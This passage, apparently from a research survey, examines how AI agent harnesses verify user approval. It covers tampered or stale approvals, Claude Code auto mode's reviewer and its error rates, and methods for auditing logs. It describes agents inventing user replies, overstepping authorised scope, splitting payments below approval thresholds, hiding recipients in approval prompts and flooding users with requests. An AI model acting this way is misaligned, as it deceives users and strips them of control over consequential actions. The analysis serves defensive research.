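Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten existing agent frameworks and found that many don't tie the approval to the action. Of the eight approval mechanisms where they could measure this, three passed and one partly passed. In the other four, including LangGraph's and Pydantic AI's, the action could change between approval and execution. In five frameworks, restoring an older copy of the session made a used approval valid again. A harness should therefore keep its list of used approvals outside the session's saved state.

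Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, tests a prototype that also compares hashes. It refused all three attempts to swap the action after approval, which Weng calls a demonstration of correctness, not an empirical finding. The prototype takes about 0.06 milliseconds to analyse a command. Weng requires approvals to travel over a channel the agent can't answer, but assumes this channel instead of building it, and so assumes that the agent can't invent a "yes".

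An approval can also be real but out of date. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered the action that ran, and in 5, the facts behind the approval had since changed. Santos-Grueiro proposes checking the approval at the moment the action takes effect. In one experiment, agents fixed bugs and published the result, but their approval to publish lapsed without notice. A service that checked only whether the files had changed accepted all 12 unauthorised publications, while one that also checked the approval accepted none. In 11 of the 12 cases, the agents then published to a test system they were still allowed to use. The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds.

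Santos-Grueiro also shows how a badly written check can combine parts of different approvals into one that nobody gave. Suppose a support ticket is now at version 8. One approval is still valid but covers version 7, and another covers version 8 but its owner has withdrawn it. Software that checks separately for a valid approval and for one that covers the current version finds both and lets the change through. The remedy is to require all the evidence to come from the same approval.

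*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether agents stop acting while they wait for approval. When the model requested several actions in one step, all five frameworks that ask for approval before an action held the action that needed it and ran the others. If one of those others can't be undone, the user's refusal comes too late. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, all 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request ran during the pause, and none of the 694 later actions did.

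GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, combined a call that needed approval with others in 14 percent of all runs and 75 percent of runs on one cleanup task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4 percent. The other calls in this test were harmless lookups, so the rates show how often models combine calls, not how often doing so causes harm. In more natural customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time. Khan's fix is a separate program that every action must pass through. It blocked all the failures Khan had measured and took about a millisecond per change.

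| Study | Failures tested | Whether it tests an invented "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Kodathala and colleagues | Changed actions, reused approvals, false descriptions, floods of requests | Yes, by construction and proof, without measuring real agents |
| Weng | False descriptions, changed actions | No, it assumes a channel the agent can't answer |
| Santos-Grueiro | Withdrawn approvals, approvals for a different action | No, though a proof covers approvals pieced together from real ones |
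| Khan | Actions that run during a pause, after a cancellation or twice | No, it leaves the authenticity of approvals to the operator |

### Actions that no one put behind a gate

An approval gate has no effect on actions that don't pass through it, such as the swimsuit purchase that Instinct's agent made with store credit. Developers can leave such gaps without noticing. Claude Code, for example, doesn't ask the user to approve a call that a rule already allows. Anthropic advises developers to use a hook if they want to check those calls too.

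Two of the attacks by Kodathala and colleagues succeeded against every design, including the strongest gate, because the gateway's policy allowed the actions without requiring approval. In one, the agent split a payment into pieces too small to need approval. A limit on the total then prevented this. In the other, the agent wrote to its memory and claimed that a user had asked for it, which is close to fabricating an approval.

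Agents also give consent on websites, where the harness may treat the decision as an ordinary click. An approval gate that covers only payments and file deletion would not stop that click. *Invisible Consent* reports experiments in which browser agents were shown a cookie banner at the start of a task. Without instructions about privacy, they accepted the cookies in 84.5 percent of the 6,169 trials in which they responded to the banner explicitly.

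### Standing permissions and questions about preferences

Many users choose "always allow" to avoid repeated prompts. The harness then has a real record of their approval, but the record may cover more than they intended, as Robb found when Muse sold his keyboard. Joshi lists three possible scopes for the permission: the exact command, all commands that begin the same way, or everything a tool can do. Whichever the user chooses, the prompt should show what the permission covers before the harness saves it.

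Kodathala and colleagues' gateway creates narrower permissions. Each one applies to a single tool and session, expires, and allows a limited number of uses. Recipients, accounts and file paths must stay the same, but the amount can vary up to a cap. In their simulations with a careful approver, these permissions cut the success rate of the agent's attempts to reuse an approval for a different recipient from 20 percent to zero. With a careless approver, the rate rose from 30 to 70 percent, because one thoughtless click also approved every later action the permission covered.

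Software can also wrongly record a user's answer to a question as approval. If an agent asks which branches are out of date and the user picks fix-login, the user has described the branch but hasn't asked anyone to delete it. In applications built on Claude Code, such questions and permission requests reach the developer's code through the same function, so a developer could easily treat the answers alike. An answer to such a question should never create an approval record, so that deleting the branch still triggers its own prompt unless a standing permission covers it.

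### Prompts that misdescribe the action

An approval record shows that the user clicked Allow, but the user may have read a false description. This happens most easily when the agent writes the approval prompt. In one test by Kodathala and colleagues, the user asked the agent to send a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to another address. Its description mentioned only the boss. A prompt built from the actual tool call listed both recipients.

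In 609 simulated attacks, the agent described the user's task but requested a different action. The attacks succeeded 54 percent of the time when the agent wrote the approval prompt and 3 percent when the gateway wrote it. The approver was a program that compared the prompt with the task. With a different approver, which believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on screen, the gateway's prompt helped only after the researchers removed the explanation.

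Some approval software can't show users the difference between two actions. Kodathala and colleagues tested a feature of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, that lets a tool's server show the user a form. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical forms, and each payment went through after its form was accepted.

A prompt can also be accurate without showing the consequences. The command to run a script may look harmless whatever the script contains. Weng's prototype therefore reads the script, decodes disguised commands, and marks whatever it can't analyse as uninspectable. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* proposes a trial run to find the call's actual effect, because the same call can have a different effect if the underlying data changes.

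### People who approve without reading

The only measured approval rate available comes from Anthropic. According to tianpan.co (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission prompts and that this leads to approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A careful user would also approve 93 percent of the requests if that share were reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove inattention by itself. To measure inattention, a researcher would have to mix in requests that the user ought to refuse and count how many the user approved. Weng leaves studies with people to later work, as do Kodathala and colleagues.

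When an agent invents a user's approval, a software gate still prompts the user before the agent can act. A user who clicks Allow out of habit then gives real approval. That user would probably have noticed nothing without the gate, so the gate does no harm, but it protects users only to the extent that they pay attention to the prompt.

An agent can also wear the user down with many approval requests. None of the seven mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues could test limited the number of requests within a run, and in five frameworks a single turn produced 20 at once. Their own gateway allows one open prompt per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. Flooding the user with requests still succeeded 45 to 60 percent of the time against a simulated user who sometimes misses details.

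### Interruptions, and when an action needs no gate

Asking users for approval less often may keep them more attentive, but it leaves more actions unchecked. Weng measured this tradeoff with a prototype that lets certain trusted commands through without asking. On 1,330 documented ways to misuse ordinary programs, it let 10.0 percent through without asking, all through trusted programs. On 28,798 examples of normal use, it asked for approval 95.9 percent of the time, and few people would read that many prompts. Trusting more commands would reduce the prompts but let more misuse through.

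Asking only about consequential actions interrupts users much less. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway averaged 0.75 prompts per task on 97 harmless tasks, all of which succeeded with simulated approvers. The researchers also simulated a user who grows less careful with each prompt. Attacks succeeded in 35 percent of sessions when the gateway asked about everything, 62 percent when it asked about nothing, and 31 percent when it asked only about amounts and new payees. These rates depend on how quickly the simulated user is assumed to tire, so the small advantage of asking selectively over asking about everything is uncertain.

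Reversible actions are the best candidates for running without prior approval. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system for shell commands that takes a snapshot of the workspace and decides whether to approve a command before its effects become permanent. If the system rejects the command, it rolls the effects back. This works for files inside the workspace, but restoring a snapshot can't undo a sent email or a payment.

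An action can reasonably go ahead without a gate if the user can undo it easily and completely, will find out about it in time, and no one else is likely to act on it first. Janus's commit meets these conditions, since he could remove it from his own copy of the project. Publishing Dwyer's draft does not, because readers could see the typos before he took the page down. Deleting the fix-login branch may or may not meet them. If the harness records the branch's last commit first, the user can restore the branch in seconds, but if the deletion also shuts down a test server, the data on that server may be gone.

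## Reviewing actions and logs for missing approval

If an action has no approval gate, a reviewer model can still judge it before it runs, or an auditor can search the logs afterwards for actions that relied on approval nobody gave. Both need records that separate the user's words from the agent's.

### How auto mode reviews an action

In Claude Code's auto mode, a reviewer model decides whether to allow actions in the user's place, but many actions never reach it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the harness first applies the user's rules, then allows read-only actions and most file edits in the working folder. The reviewer checks the rest, including shell commands and web requests.

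Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages:

1. A fast filter answers with a single token, block or allow. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
2. If the filter answers "block", the model receives the same input again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.

After a block, the agent can look for a safer route or ask the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

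The reviewer must treat everything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question. The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md file and the agent's tool calls, apart from read-only lookups. The harness removes tool results and the agent's prose.

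### Why the agent's own messages are left out

Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user "implicitly approved it earlier" or, in an extreme case, by inventing a reply from the user.

In Dwyer's typo case, a reviewer of this kind would have received his real request and the call to deploy, but not the invented "Please deploy". Auto mode blocks production deployments by default, so it would probably have stopped this one. A reviewer that read the whole conversation would have found what looked like an order from Dwyer, and in Hu's experiments some reviewer models readily accepted unsupported claims of authorisation.

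Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer other inputs. When it was also given the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a set of real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

Leaving out the agent's messages makes real approval harder to interpret. If the agent asks in plain text whether to delete old-backups and the user types "yes", the reviewer receives the "yes" without the question. If the agent then deletes a different folder, the reviewer has little evidence that the user didn't approve it.

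The method also misses actions that skip the reviewer. The agents that wrote code against bjackman's and bretonium's wishes were presumably editing files in the working folder, which auto mode allows without review. Janus's commit would have reached the reviewer, but the reviewer doesn't block simple local commits by default. Auto mode mainly checks for dangerous actions, so a harmless-looking action can pass without anyone's consent.

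### An invented reply stored as the user's

If the harness stores an invented reply under the user's role label, the reviewer receives it along with the user's real messages. The invented reply may do more harm than having no message at all. Anthropic divides the reviewer's block rules into hard and soft ones, and a user message that describes the exact action overrides the soft ones. An invented "Tear down the H100 too" would probably qualify. The hard rules would still apply, but by default they cover only sending data to outsiders.

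Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, came close to testing whether a reviewer would accept a user reply that the agent had invented. They wanted to know which unnecessary actions auto mode would allow, so they used the system prompt to make the agent propose such actions. When they put the same instruction in the user's input instead, auto mode allowed every call they presented. They mention this as a check on their method and don't say how many calls it involved. Auto mode's reviewer was also right to treat the instruction as user input, because the researchers had put it there, but an invented reply in the same place would look the same.

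No published log shows Claude Code storing an invented reply this way, but the way subagents receive instructions creates a similar risk. A subagent receives the main agent's instructions as a user message, so if the main agent invents an approval and then delegates the task, the task looks fully authorised. Since version 2.1.178, auto mode has therefore reviewed the task description before the subagent starts, while it is still recognisable as the main agent's choice. Summaries that the harness inserts as user messages can mislead a reviewer in the same way.

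### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic published these error rates for the reviewer:

| Test | Sample | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, in Anthropic employees' real use | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second row is the most relevant to consent. Its 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine misses, and with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent.

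In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had approved the action. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the reviewer took this as approval for a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. Anthropic tried to correct this with better prompts but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

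*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0 percent of those it should have stopped. More than a third of the actions were edits to project files, which the reviewer never received. Among the 160 actions it did judge, the reviewer missed 70.3 percent of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocked 31.9 percent of the authorised ones.

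Ji and colleagues point out that these results don't contradict Anthropic's, because ordinary work contains far fewer ambiguous requests. The results are also from April 2026, and Anthropic has since added many block rules and moved the reviewer from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

### A worked example with an invented base rate

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 rest on a fabricated approval and 9,980 are harmless and authorised. The figure of 20 is invented, because nobody has measured the real one. If the reviewer misses 17 percent of the bad actions and wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of the others, the expected numbers are:

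- caught: 20 × 0.83 = 16.6
- missed: 20 × 0.17 = 3.4
- wrongly blocked: 9,980 × 0.004 = 39.9

The reviewer would block about 57 actions, and only 29 percent of those blocks would be correct. The other published rates give quite different results:

| Error rates used | Caught | Missed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, both stages | 17 | 3 | 40 |
| Anthropic, first stage alone | 19 | 1 | 848 |
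| Ji and colleagues, actions the reviewer judged | 6 | 14 | 3,184 |

The second stage lets two more bad actions through but avoids about 800 wrong blocks. The last row applies rates from deliberately vague tasks to every action, so it is not a forecast for ordinary work.

All three rows assume that the reviewer catches fabricated approvals as often as it caught the unauthorised actions in the tests. It could do better when the invented reply is in the agent's own turn, because it never receives that text, and much worse when the reply is under the user's label. If 5 of the 20 were under the user's label and the reviewer allowed them all, it would catch about 12 and miss about 8.

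### Anthropic's comparison with manual approval

Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode and manual approval when it made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. It used sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10.

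The first scale measured the severity of harm. A fully reversible action on the user's own computer scored 0, damage such as deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3 percent contained an action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every level of severity tested.

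This is evidence about unrequested harm, but not specifically about fabricated approval. The second scale doesn't distinguish approval the agent invented from real approval it applied too broadly. In a manual session, the user may also have clicked Allow for an action they never asked for.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Anthropic evaluated its own product, and it doesn't report the number of sessions or whether it checked the model's grades against human grades. Users mostly chose their own mode, and those who work on production systems may have preferred manual approval. If so, their sessions would contain more serious accidents regardless of which mode was safer.

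Another problem is that the two percentages have different denominators, because each covers only the flagged sessions in its mode. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic's systems flagged 10 percent of manual sessions and 26 percent of auto mode sessions. Harmful cases would then make up 0.63 percent of all manual sessions and 0.62 percent of all auto mode sessions, and the advantage would almost disappear. Without the real flagging rates, nobody can tell how the modes compare across all sessions.

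Anthropic's other experiment has a better design, because differences between the users of each mode can't explain its result. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same ones. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and an obviously dangerous command tests attention more than judgement about consent. These results also need more independent confirmation, as Willison (2026) said of the prompt-injection results in the same announcement.

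### Matching claims of consent to input records

An audit can find fabricated approvals that a reviewer missed if it uses a record that the agent didn't write. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a method for checking claims such as "a person approves every external email". The auditor first establishes which policy, period and actions the claim covers, which records would show whether it is true, who writes those records, and what would count as a violation.

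In Zhao's constructed example, an agent emails a document to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat interface, and the mail gateway's log shows the delivery. But the separate server that issues permissions logged none for this email. If that server's log is complete, this one email disproves the claim. For another email, the server's log has been lost, so the auditor can't decide whether it was permitted.

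The same approach works for fabricated approval:

1. List every passage in the transcript where the agent states or assumes that the user agreed, including replies in the user's voice.
2. For each passage, look for a typed message or click that the harness recorded where the agent's tools can't write.
3. Check that the input came before the action, answered the agent's question and covered what the agent did.
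4. Count the claims without a match, and count separately those that fall in a gap in the log.

An invented day of work might produce this list:

| Claim in the transcript | Record of the user's input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:04, "You approved the cleanup" | 10:03, "yes" to a question about the cleanup | Matched |
| 11:20, "Yes, go ahead and commit!" | Nothing from 11:02 to 11:31, and the log is complete | Unmatched |
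| 14:10, "As you confirmed, I'm deploying" | 14:08, "looks good" about the page layout | Unmatched, because the input answered a different question |
| 16:40, "The user signed off on the migration" | Log missing for that hour | Undecidable |

Two of the three claims the auditor could check have no approval behind them. A program that only looked for some input shortly before each claim would have passed the third.

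The auditor should also start from each action and check whether the user approved it, because an agent can act on an assumed approval without mentioning it. Zhao explains that digital signatures can show that nobody changed the log's entries, but not that the log contains every event.

Claude Code's transcript is not enough for such an audit because it is a file on the user's computer, which the agent might alter. In auto mode, a reviewer blocks the agent from writing to it, but that protection depends on a model's decision. Claude Code can also send the user's prompts to a separate logging service through OpenTelemetry, a common logging standard. Version 2.1.193 added the model's responses, according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.193*. If the service runs on a machine the agent can't reach, an auditor can compare its logs with the transcript. Logs from before version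 2.1.183 need extra care because Claude Code then treated scheduled tasks and webhooks as keyboard input, so an auditor could mistake them for the user's approval.

### Why the agent's answer is weak evidence

Asking the agent whether it had approval is quicker than reviewing the logs but less reliable, because the model answers from the same conversation that contains the invented "yes" and may attribute it to the user, as Dwyer's agent did.

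An agent's claim that the user approved an action is weak evidence if the agent would often make that claim either way. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that an agent says "you approved it" 95 percent of the time when the user did and 80 percent of the time when it made the approval up. An auditor who first thought real and made-up approval equally likely would then put the chance of real approval at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54 percent.

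An auditor learns more by asking the agent to quote the approval exactly and say where it appears. The auditor can then search the input log for those words to determine whether the approval was given.

### What users can do now

Users of Claude Code can add an *ask rule* for actions that must wait for a person, which forces a permission prompt even in auto mode. A *deny rule* blocks an action. These rules match the text of a command, so they can miss variants. Anthropic warns that an ask rule for commands beginning with "git push" doesn't catch the same push written as "git -C" followed by a folder name, and suggests a hook that inspects the whole command. It still recommends that users review the actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

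Users can also state a limit in the conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". In auto mode, the reviewer then blocks matching actions until the user lifts the limit in a later message, even if the agent judges that the condition has been met. But the limit affects only actions that reach the reviewer, so "don't write any code" wouldn't stop edits in the working folder. The limit can also be lost when the conversation is compacted, and an invented "I've reviewed it" message labelled as the user's could presumably lift it.

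A third option is a standing instruction in CLAUDE.md, such as "After you ask me a question, end your turn and wait for my answer." The reviewer in auto mode also reads this file. No published experiment appears to have tested whether such an instruction prevents fabricated approval, though several have tested other written limits.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway through and had a model play the user from there. In one scenario, the agent needed to edit a file that turned out to be write-protected. Once CLAUDE.md explicitly prohibited bypassing the protection, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped entirely, but Kimi K3 continued. In another scenario, the user only asked "how" and "why" questions, and Kimi K3 treated them as instructions about twice as often as the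 next-highest model.

Stating limits in the user's request can also have a large effect on whether agents overstep. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gave agents harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder that also held a backup of passwords and keys. In matched scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what the user had authorised, but overstepped in 17.1 percent of cases when the prompt didn't.

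*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) describes compliance with individual instructions in such files as "strongly bimodal", meaning it clusters at two levels instead of around an average. An instruction to wait could fall into either group, so it would need its own test even if other instructions got good results.

Users should back up a written instruction with a rule that the harness enforces, though this is often impossible. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) used a classifier to estimate that Claude Code's built-in controls could cover 16.6 percent of the security rules in CLAUDE.md files, and human labels suggest that even this is too high. "Never commit secrets", for example, depends on the content of a file, which a permission rule can't inspect. "Ask me before you push" is easier to enforce because it concerns a particular command, which an ask rule can hold until the user responds.
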